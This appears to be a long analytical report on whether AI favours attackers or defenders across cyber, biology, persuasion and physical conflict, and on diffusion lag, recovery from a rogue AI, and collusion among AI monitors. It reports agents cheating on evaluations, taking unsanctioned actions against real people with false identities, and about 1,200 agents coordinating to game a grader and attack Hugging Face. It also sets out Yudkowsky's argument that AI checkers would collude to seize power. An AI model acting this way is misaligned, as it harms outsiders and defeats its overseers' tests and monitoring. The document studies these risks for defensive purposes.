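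These results are better evidence about attack than about the balance between attack and defence, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the agents weren't penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason not to rely too much on any single score.

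There is less evidence that AI helps defenders, but it comes from real systems. AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of their research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several, including one nobody had noticed that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar trial in the British government. But repairing mistakes doesn't show how much harder a system has become to attack, so we can't tell from these results whether AI has helped defenders more than the simulated attacks suggest it could help attackers.

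Defenders also don't have to increase their defences in proportion to the number of attacks. Suppose an intruder has to get past several checks, each of which independently stops 90% of attempts. If AI lets attackers make 1,000 times as many attempts, three more checks keep the number of successes the same, and six more would offset a million times as many attempts. This only works if the checks fail independently. One administrator's stolen password may get an intruder past all of them, and attackers who learn from their failures will look for such shared weaknesses.

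The guess that attackers have a moderate advantage therefore holds up for poorly defended networks but remains untested for well-defended ones. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that AI's net effect will vary from tool to tool and that decisions about research and deployment can change it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side is ahead, since the aim should be to favour defence either way. That is sensible advice for choosing what to fund, but it is less helpful for judging whether a world of many AI systems can last, because that depends on how much defence still has to improve.

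### Two attacks on real targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude models, which it described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, and the group got into a small number of its targets.

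Claude's errors and Anthropic's monitoring limited the damage. Claude sometimes overstated or invented its findings, so the attackers had to check its work, and Anthropic could see what its customers were doing and cut them off. Attackers will have less checking to do as models become more reliable. Monitoring of this kind is possible only when attackers use a model hosted by a company that watches for misuse. A group running an open-weight model on its own machines would have had no provider to notice it. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked.

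The other case involved no malicious actor. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see everything the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Such actions occurred in about one in five of the Mythos 5 runs and one in 35 of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent rather than separate decisions to attack someone.

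In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

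So ordinary precautions worked, but AISI says that in several cases they only narrowly did so and depended on somebody being alert. The agents were trying to solve the challenge, not to cause harm, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led them to think they couldn't solve it within the rules. A system that set out to do damage might choose its targets better. Later models may also behave worse. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

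Somebody caught both of these cases. Neither report would include an attack that nobody noticed, which is why AISI has started reviewing its older evaluations. The record can therefore show that defences sometimes work, but not how often.

### Biology

The case for an attacker's advantage seems strongest in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that attackers currently have the advantage and suggested that AI might increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a reason why better AI might not protect defenders. A very capable system for predicting how proteins behave may still be unable to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker system.

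Delay also hurts the defender. If an outbreak doubles every week and nothing else slows it, it will be about a million times its original size when a treatment reaches people after 20 weeks, but only about a thousand times if the treatment takes ten. AI could make an enormous difference by saving those ten weeks, but only if designing the treatment takes most of the time. If safety trials, manufacturing and delivery take up most of the 20 weeks, a faster design changes little.

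How much AI helps attackers is easier to study, and in the largest public trial, AI helped less than many people feared. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

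The trial had only nine successes in total, so it gave little information about the size of the effect. A trial this small would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

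The trial also stopped well short of a real attack. Participants had free use of a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. But they were novices working alone, and AI might help a trained team in quite different ways. The trial's greatest limitation is its date, June to August 2025. One reason the models helped so little was that they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models tend to stop making such mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

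In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the data used to train open-weight protein models was effective at removing dangerous abilities without removing much else. But the protection may not last if someone trains the model further. The judgement that biology strongly favours attack therefore rests more on how hard defence is than on any help AI has yet given attackers in a laboratory.

### Persuasion and physical attack

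Whether persuasion favours the attacker depends a lot on how many people the attacker has to persuade. An attacker who wants a password needs to fool only one employee. If each employee has a one in 1,000 chance of falling for a message, sending it to 1,000 of them gives the attacker a 63% chance of success, and AI makes it easy to write 1,000 different messages. An attacker who wants to win an election has to persuade a large share of the voters while opponents argue back with AI of their own, so repeated attempts help much less. Attackers may therefore find it harder to gain a decisive advantage by persuading a whole population than by deceiving a few people in important positions.

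The July 2026 incident is one small piece of evidence. The agent failed to persuade the software project's maintainer with its false identities, but a person who reviews strangers' code has more reason to be suspicious than most people. Defenders can also have AI screen messages or give a second opinion. This protects people from outsiders but makes them depend on the AI adviser, which gives attackers a reason to corrupt it.

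The evidence on physical attack comes mainly from military history and theory. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion resembles their model of software flaws. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of attacking troops, and each defending unit can stop two attacking ones. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops. If each side has two units, 1.2 units get through. If each has four, 0.8 get through, and if each has five, none do. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, which France had built along only part of its border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would probably have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

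Cheap robots could add to both armies in this way, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against swarms of drones may follow the same pattern. They doubt that defence against missiles does. With missiles, growth on both sides could keep favouring the attacker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping one missile and that a single hit sinks a ship. A ship with ten interceptors then has about an 11% chance of surviving ten missiles. If both sides double their numbers, the chance falls to about 1%. This happens because each added interceptor can also miss, whereas more spending on a wall eventually closes its gaps.

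### Whether one weak domain is enough

These differences between domains lead to a pessimistic argument. If an attacker can take over the world by winning in just one domain, the defence as a whole is no better than its weakest part. Good cybersecurity, for example, would not protect people from a plague.

Strengthening the weakest defence can reduce risk more than perfecting the strong ones. Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of holding out in each of four domains and a 60% chance in a fifth. Their chance of holding out in all five is about 58%. Making the four strong domains perfect would raise it only to 60%, while raising the weak one to 90% would bring it to about 86%. Spending on the domain AI defends best, which may well be software at the moment, could therefore leave most of the danger in place.

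But the conclusion follows only if winning in one domain is enough, and that depends on what the attacker wants. One domain may be enough for mass killing, but it probably isn't for lasting control. A rogue AI that broke into every computer network would still need electricity, replacement chips and people to repair the machines, at least until robots could do that work. It would also have to survive people's response once they noticed. Failure at any necessary step would stop the plan, so if it needed four independent successes, each with a 70% chance, it would have a 24% chance overall.

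Defenders therefore benefit from anything that adds a step to an attacker's plan, such as keeping weapons off computer networks or making sure that a power station can run by hand. Automation removes steps, so if people handed factories, the power supply and armed forces to AI systems, an attacker who won in software would also win in most other domains, and the pessimistic argument would be much closer to the truth.

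### Whether obeying the law handicaps defenders

Aligned systems that work for law-abiding people can't do some things that a rogue AI can. A rogue AI can break into computers to run copies of itself, steal money and pay people to do its work. A company that discovers one of those copies on somebody else's computer usually has no right to break in and delete it. The company needs the owner's permission or help from the police, who may have no authority if the computer is abroad. If the rogue AI breaks no law until it is ready to attack, the police may have no grounds to act before then. Good systems may therefore not have permission to stop bad ones, which is a gap in LeCun's idea that they will.

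The law also helps defenders a great deal. They can do business openly, which a rogue AI in hiding would struggle to do, and they can share warnings with competitors and ask a court to freeze an account. In both real cases, the defenders had all the authority they needed and didn't have to break into anything. Anthropic was dealing with its own customers and AISI with its own machines. When AISI's agents left material on GitHub, a code-sharing website, AISI told the company, and the two removed it together.

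If the law only made each dollar of defence somewhat less useful, it would do little harm to a large majority, just as a one-off alignment tax would. Delay is a more serious problem, because 99 times as many resources don't help if an attack takes six hours and a court order takes three days. Governments could settle in advance who may disconnect a machine in an emergency, and with whose permission, without letting every company's AI attack whatever it classifies as dangerous. Broad powers of that kind would also be dangerous, because a government or a company could use them against its rivals.

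### What history suggests

Maxwell Tabarrok argues more generally in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that new technology rarely shifts the balance between attack and defence. Weapons and computers have improved enormously over the centuries, but both attackers and defenders have had the improvements, and the harm that attackers do has not grown to match. On this view, people who expect AI to upset the balance need a reason to think that it differs from the earlier inventions that didn't.

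According to Lawfare, attackers have had the advantage in cyberspace for decades. If so, a world where attack has some advantage can still work without defenders stopping every attack, because most break-ins do limited damage and the victims recover.

Harm can stay steady even when the balance shifts towards attack, though. If attacks become cheaper, for example, defenders may keep harm at the same level by spending twice as much. The history also has the survivorship problem that affects forests and markets, since no one would be left to write it after a weapon had killed everyone. And it mostly covers harms that people could recover from. Suppose the balance never changed again, and left a 1% chance each year of an attack that civilisation couldn't survive. Most decades would pass without such an attack, but the chance of getting through a century would be only about 37%.

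## How much time defenders have before a capability spreads

Defences only help if they are in place before the attack. Defenders get their best chance to prepare in the months when a new capability exists but few people have it. If a careful company has the first AI system that can find flaws in every common web browser, browser developers can use it to repair those flaws before criminals have anything similar. The diffusion lag is the time from when the first system has a capability to when that capability is widely available.

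### Why capabilities spread

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown report that training a model to recognise what is in a photograph with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computation that chips provided per dollar was doubling about every two years, and better algorithms were halving the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. If both trends held for a model that cost $100 million to train, training an equally good one would cost about $8 million two years later and about $600,000 four years later.

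Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because it lets more people reach the same performance. The same improvements also have a performance effect. A company that still spends $100 million two years later gets the equivalent of almost 13 times as much computation. Smaller developers can therefore reach capabilities they couldn't before, while the largest investors still reach new ones first. Those investors have also extended their lead by raising their budgets, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

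This order of events helps defenders, since the first companies to reach a dangerous capability are few and easy to identify. But events don't always follow it. Some capabilities have a ceiling, which lets everyone else catch up. Once a program reads nearly all handwritten digits correctly, for example, a better one is hardly more useful. Specialised models can also need little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth as much as GPT-3. A dangerous biology model could therefore come from a small laboratory that nobody was watching, leaving defenders no head start.

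Capabilities can also spread without anyone training a new model. A developer that releases an open-weight model can't take it back, and a thief who copies a closed model's parameters gets the capability immediately. Secrecy slows the spread. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023, so rivals had to rediscover its methods or hire people who knew them.

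### The lag in 2026

Epoch AI's four-month average lag for open-weight models comes from comparing release dates. For example, Kimi K2.6, by the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had come out five months earlier. The lag looks longer when measured in points, because the average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points, so these figures don't show the lag shrinking.

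The index covers general ability, and the lag for any one dangerous skill could be quite different. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Some attackers also don't have to wait for open weights. The state-sponsored group that misused Claude in 2025 had access to a leading closed model from the start. An attacker with only a home computer may have to wait much longer than four months, because the best open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has.

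For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On short tasks that each test one skill, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched a model from almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

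AISI also found that a long attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. So by the time a capability reaches open-weight models, attackers may be able to afford many more attempts at using it. V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI's staff got past the refusals by asking again.

The estimate covers only cyber skills and doesn't predict when open-weight models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Later test results are mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its American counterpart, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview first did. But Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average,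 compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, but never got as far as running code of its own choosing. The best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

The lag therefore seems to have been about three months for completing the network attack once, and longer for completing such attacks reliably. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills.

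Even a few months gives defenders a substantial advantage at the current pace. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the defenders' model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the attackers' model can if the lag is four months, and 2.8 times as long if it is seven.

### A simple timing model

Whether a few months' lead is enough depends on how long the attack and the defence take to prepare. Suppose the defender gets a new capability first and starts building defences that take *D* months to install. The attacker gets the capability *L* months later and needs another *A* months to prepare an attack. The attack succeeds if *A* + *L* is less than *D*. With a four-month lag and one month of preparation, the attacker is ready at the end of month five, so the attack succeeds if the defences take more than five months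 to install.

| Months to install defences | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | Defences are ready two months before the attack |
| 5 | Defences are ready just in time |
| 8 | The defender is exposed for three months |

In the last case, the defender could close the gap by working faster, making the attack harder to prepare, or delaying the capability's spread by another three months. It could also start earlier: if it saw the capability coming three months in advance and knew what to build, the eight-month defence would be ready in month five.

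Small changes in timing matter most when the attacker and the defence would be ready at about the same time. In December 2026, AISI reported tests on a simulated company network built to be hard to attack, with no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If an attack takes less than a day instead of a month, the attacker in the example is ready at the start of month five, and a defence that takes five months is almost a month too late.

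The real attack time could be longer, because AISI's network had automatic protection but no staff or AI responding to the intrusion. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A large attack also takes more preparation than breaking into one network. Still, if attack times keep falling, the lag will make up nearly all the time defenders have.

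In the model, defenders fare much worse if the attacker gets the capability first. Suppose a misaligned AI gets it four months before anyone else. The AI is ready to attack after one month, while the defender doesn't start until month four and can't finish installing even the quickest defence in the table until month seven. Only defences that already exist, or that don't depend on the new capability, would help.

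These times are uncertain, so a defender who expects to finish before an attacker may still finish later. Suppose the defender needs four months to build defences, give or take two. Suppose also that the attacker gets the capability four months after the defender, give or take one, and then needs one month to carry out the attack, give or take half a month. If these times are independent and normally distributed, with the margins as standard deviations, the defender expects to finish a month before the attacker but has about a one in three chance of finishing after.

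Defences also reach organisations at different times. If half of the organisations that still lack a fix install it every two months, 18% still lack it after five months and 6% after eight. A criminal who needs only one victim can find one at either point, but an attacker who has to disable most of a country's hospitals at once would do better to strike early.

Defenders can start preparing only once someone knows about the capability. Pilz and colleagues note that without thorough testing, developers may not discover a dangerous ability until they have released the model to the public, including people who mean harm. A company that takes two months to notice what its model can do has used up half of a four-month lag. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require the largest developers to test for such abilities and share what they find.

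### Using the interval

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a capability spreads. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that keeping a capability away from most people gets harder as its cost falls, and would eventually require very intrusive control over ordinary computing. She would rather assume it will spread and use the buffer to prepare. For example, if a company found that its newest model could help a novice make a virus, governments could tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA before cheaper models could do the same.

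This plan's strength is that it doesn't require controls to last forever. But when the defence takes longer than the buffer, as in the eight-month example, adaptation alone isn't enough. Governments would also have to lengthen the buffer, perhaps by protecting model parameters from theft or temporarily limiting who may hold the capability.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to start building defences before there is any warning. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) calls for "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. People would speed up technologies that help them protect themselves but don't readily help anyone attack or dominate others. His examples include cleaner indoor air, which slows the spread of epidemics, and software that developers can mathematically prove is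 secure.

Such defences don't require anyone to guess which attack will come. A ventilation system that removes most airborne particles helps against a new virus as well as a known one, and gives its owner no power over anyone else. Other technologies are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. A program that finds software flaws, for example, is as useful for exploiting them as for repairing them. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin accepted that this approach might be too slow if very capable AI arrived soon. As a last resort, he discussed sharply cutting the world's available computing power for a year or two to give people more time.

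Another way to gain time is to have AI do much of the defensive work. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems can greatly speed up safety work but can't yet overpower people who take reasonable precautions. He wants people to use AI in this period to make systems safer, judge risks better and help developers hold back when they need to. Otherwise, AI will mostly speed up the creation of more capable AI.

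How much this helps depends on which parts of the work AI can speed up. Suppose a defence takes eight months, six for research and programming and two for testing and installation. If AI makes the research and programming five times as fast, the defence takes 3.2 months and is ready before the attacker in the earlier example. If research and programming take only two of the eight months, the same speedup leaves a total of 6.4 months, which is too late. Carlsmith's plan also needs AI systems whose work people can trust before alignment is fully solved. It is easier to trust a software fix, which people can test, than a judgement that a new model is safe to run.

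### Early access for defenders

A company that reaches a capability first can give it to defenders before anyone else. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used Project Glasswing to give access to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could look for flaws in that software. It didn't offer the model to the public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes the company's warning that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who were not committed to using them safely.

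Finding the flaws was much faster than fixing them. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, but that developers had so far repaired less than 1% of what it had found. This count dates from the start of the programme, so it shows the size of the initial backlog but not how much of it was eventually repaired. Mozilla moved quickly, and a Firefox release later that month fixed 271 flaws that the model had found.

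Even after that, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found the 81 Firefox flaws that PYMNTS reported. Mozilla may have introduced some of them in the meantime, and others may have been there all along. Either way, one round of early access wasn't enough, so defenders will probably need early access to each new generation of models.

OpenAI divided access differently when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version did ordinary work but refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of approved testers got the model's full abilities. This makes the benefits of a general model available sooner, but it relies on the refusals to stop attackers from using its cyber abilities. Anthropic avoided this risk with Mythos Preview but made the model unavailable for any other purpose. Both approaches leave out many defenders, such as small hospitals, which are unlikely to be on either company's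 list. Each organisation added to a list is another possible source of a leak.

Releasing a patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. People who delay installing the patch are then in more danger than before. Early access therefore works best for software that updates itself. For other software, developers may need to give the most important users time to update before publishing the details.

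People dispute what happened when the lag ended. Lambert, who writes about open models, judged in early October that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level more than a month earlier, with little public sign of extra harm. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's parameters in April. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, came later that month. Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word for the expensive and turbulent adjustment he now expected.

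He still saw the strain on emergency security teams as evidence that the system was working. He also pointed to an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. A real attacker would still have had to get people to visit the site. But the lack of a disaster by October doesn't show that publishing the parameters in April would have been harmless, because defenders had months to use Mythos Preview and fix some of the flaws it found before GLM-5.3 came out.

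### Old infrastructure

Some defences take far longer to install than any lag Epoch AI or AISI has measured. Hospitals, factories and power companies run equipment that is decades old, and many can't replace it quickly even when they know it is unsafe. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixes often exist but organisations adopt them late or not at all, because of cost, a lack of skilled staff or difficulty fitting them into existing systems. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services and so have an interest in more spending, but their point about adoption is hard to dispute.

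Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make the objection more forcefully in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. Most of the methods for building largely secure computer systems have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. One is to give each program access only to what it needs, so that an intruder who takes over one program doesn't get the whole machine. But people have built software worth trillions of dollars on less secure foundations, and nobody wants to start again. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann don't expect a major attack to change this. Frightened organisations would probably spend more on the usual methods, because these count as best practice, and avoid better ones as too experimental for an emergency.

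Peterson and colleagues propose letting the secure system grow inside the old one until it can take over. Personal computers replaced much of the mainframe industry this way, after years of use alongside mainframes. Building codes for earthquakes also work gradually, by requiring owners to reinforce old buildings when they renovate them. Peterson and colleagues describe several software projects of this kind but acknowledge that none had been widely adopted when they wrote.

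Gradually replacing weak systems takes years, so it can't be finished in four to seven months, but it can reduce the number that each later capability puts at risk. In the short term, organisations can protect some old equipment without replacing it. A hospital that can't afford a new scanner may be able to disconnect the old one from the internet in an afternoon, though it would lose remote maintenance and might have to carry images between departments on a disk. AI could also make replacement cheaper by rewriting old programs, but somebody would still have to test the new ones before trusting them with patients or power stations.

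The objection is therefore strong against plans that depend on rebuilding everything in time, but weaker against those that combine quick precautions now with slow replacement, especially if organisations have also prepared for the precautions to fail.

### Recovery after a failure

Much of the harm from a successful attack depends on how quickly people can recover, which the timing model leaves out. Peterson and colleagues give the American electricity grid as an example. A cyberattack could physically damage equipment as well as software, and a region of several states might be without power for months during repairs. The insurance market Lloyd's estimated that the damage could reach $1 trillion. Spare transformers, clean backups and staff who can run a power station by hand could shorten the outage from months to days or weeks.

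Recovery is much harder if the attacker is a rogue AI that has copied itself to computers around the world. Suppose it runs on 10,000 machines and doubles that number every week. If defenders remove 90% of the copies each week, about 2,000 remain after one week, 400 after two and fewer than one after six. If they remove only 40%, the number grows by a fifth every week. To shrink the number, defenders have to find and remove more than half of the copies in the time it takes them to double. To hide, a rogue AI may leave a few copies inactive until the search is over.

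Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, considered three last resorts in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), including exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere and shutting down the internet worldwide. The electromagnetic pulse from the explosions would disable electronics on the ground, but it would also wreck power supplies and much else that people need to survive, and it might not destroy every computer running the AI. Shutting down the internet would require network operators in many countries to act together, because there is no single off switch, and they would cut off their own means of coordinating as they did so.

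The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt down the rogue AI or compete with it for computers. These might do less damage than nuclear explosions, but people could lose control of them too, and a more capable opponent might defeat them. Vermeer found serious problems with all three options and concluded that none was reliable. His assessment concerns an AI that has already spread around the world, so it supports acting sooner, while the AI still depends on a few data centres whose owners can switch them off. For that to work, governments and companies would have to agree beforehand on who gives the order, and practise carrying it out.

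## Whether AI systems would restrain one another or act together

People who want AI to help with defence usually want some AI systems to monitor others. A bank might have one AI agent write code, a second check the code for flaws, and a third watch the other two for odd behaviour. This protects the bank only if the second and third agents notice when the first does something wrong and act on it. The third premise of the optimistic argument is that well-behaved systems would do so.

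AI agents might fail to restrain one another for three reasons. They might collude against the interests of the people they work for or of the public. They might share a flaw, so that whatever fools an agent writing code also fools the agent checking it. Or they might start out reliable and pick up bad behaviour from each other. Stopping the agents from exchanging messages would make collusion harder and slow the spread of bad behaviour, but it would do nothing about a shared flaw.

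*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents with the same goal miscoordinate when they get in each other's way, and agents with different goals come into conflict when they fail to compromise. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as pricing software keeping petrol expensive. The third premise needs some conflict, because aligned systems have to oppose misaligned ones. Making AI agents better at cooperating could therefore weaken the premise. Shared flaws and spreading behaviour don't require cooperation, so they fit better under "network effects", one of seven risk factors the paper lists alongside the three kinds of failure.

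### Why collusion might be hard

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems they don't trust, if they used many different systems and had them check one another. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats the conditions that he thinks make collusion easier or harder:

| | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
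| **Systems that must take part** | Few | Many |
| **If one refuses** | The plan still works | The plan fails |
| **Histories and goals** | Similar | Different, or opposed |
| **Communication** | Any system can reach any other | Only through a few narrow channels |
| **Decisions** | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and mostly hidden |
| **Knowledge of these conditions** | Shared | Not shared |

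Drexler thinks people would often choose the conditions in the right-hand column anyway, because they are good engineering practice. For example, a company that wants a bridge design can ask several systems for proposals and several others for criticism, and let its staff choose. It doesn't need to let the systems talk to each other or remember the last bridge. A critic trying to get a dangerous design approved would have to count on every other critic passing it too.

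This assumes that people control what each system sees, in training and in use, and that the systems mostly answer questions one at a time. Many AI agents in 2026 instead run for days, share tools and hand work to one another, because that helps them get more done. Drexler's conditions also assume that someone designs the arrangement. A bank can separate its own agents, but nobody designs the world's collection of AI systems, and a rival's agent may be able to contact the bank's agents over the internet.

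### Agreements that leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks very capable systems would get around such arrangements. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he predicts that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and exclude humanity.

In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs a tiny machine and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI checks the design and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can confirm this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it does better by approving the design. People can't join the bargain because they can't reason reliably about such code. In another version, which doesn't rely on promises, the designer hides a new AI inside the design,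 built to divide the universe between the two systems, and only a superhuman checker would see it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that successfully seizing power is worth 100, split equally among the systems involved, that a failed attempt is worth nothing, and that a system gets 1 for reporting the plan to people. With one designer and one checker, each would get 50 from success, so the checker does better by joining if it thinks the plan has more than a 2% chance of working.

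Now suppose that 20 systems have to stay silent. Each one's share falls to 5, so joining is better than reporting only if the chance that the other 19 all stay silent is above 20%. If they act independently, each must be more than about 92% likely to stay silent. At 90%, the chance that all 19 do so is about 14%, so reporting is better; at 95%, it is about 38%, so joining is better.

Adding systems helps, as Drexler expects, unless the systems can become nearly certain of what the others will do, as Yudkowsky expects. Copies of the same model might be nearly certain without reading any code, because each could assume that the others would make the same decision. A larger reward for reporting would raise the break-even point if AI systems believed that people would provide it.

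The calculation in Yudkowsky's example also assumes that a takeover would serve the systems' goals, which must therefore reach far beyond their work. A system whose only goal is to answer the present question well would gain nothing from half the universe, and Drexler thinks people can obtain very capable systems like this. Yudkowsky's objection applies only once AI systems can reason about each other's code, and he says that human-level intelligences couldn't verify the designer's promise. Drexler's arrangement could therefore work for some years and then fail as the systems improved.

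### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated on a large scale without anything like the verified promises in Yudkowsky's example. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is the fullest account of how the agents cooperated.

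OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a code as proof. The test's makers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs, and the agents that caused the trouble had mostly received impossible tasks. OpenAI says it meant to keep agents apart in most of its training and testing, although it let some delegate work to others. But according to its technical report, agents first communicated with each other unexpectedly in May.

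Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI moved to a fresh system, which erased the messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents. By the next evening, some had set up two new boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first.

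More than 50 agents were using the second board within hours. About 1,200 eventually joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most were looking for a general way to cheat on the test. They had already worked out how to produce the codes, but they expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. On 11 July about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the codes.

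The agents often wrote about one another as "peers" or as a "collective". One reacted to the board with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". An agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. One of them wrote "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective", then tried to postpone the experiment, but seems to have gone ahead in the end.

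Few agents joined only to help others. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The systems found an interest in the grader in 97 cases and a wish to help other agents in 21, though the investigators didn't check these labels in detail. A general way to cheat would have benefited every agent with an impossible task, so most of the agents didn't need to bargain.

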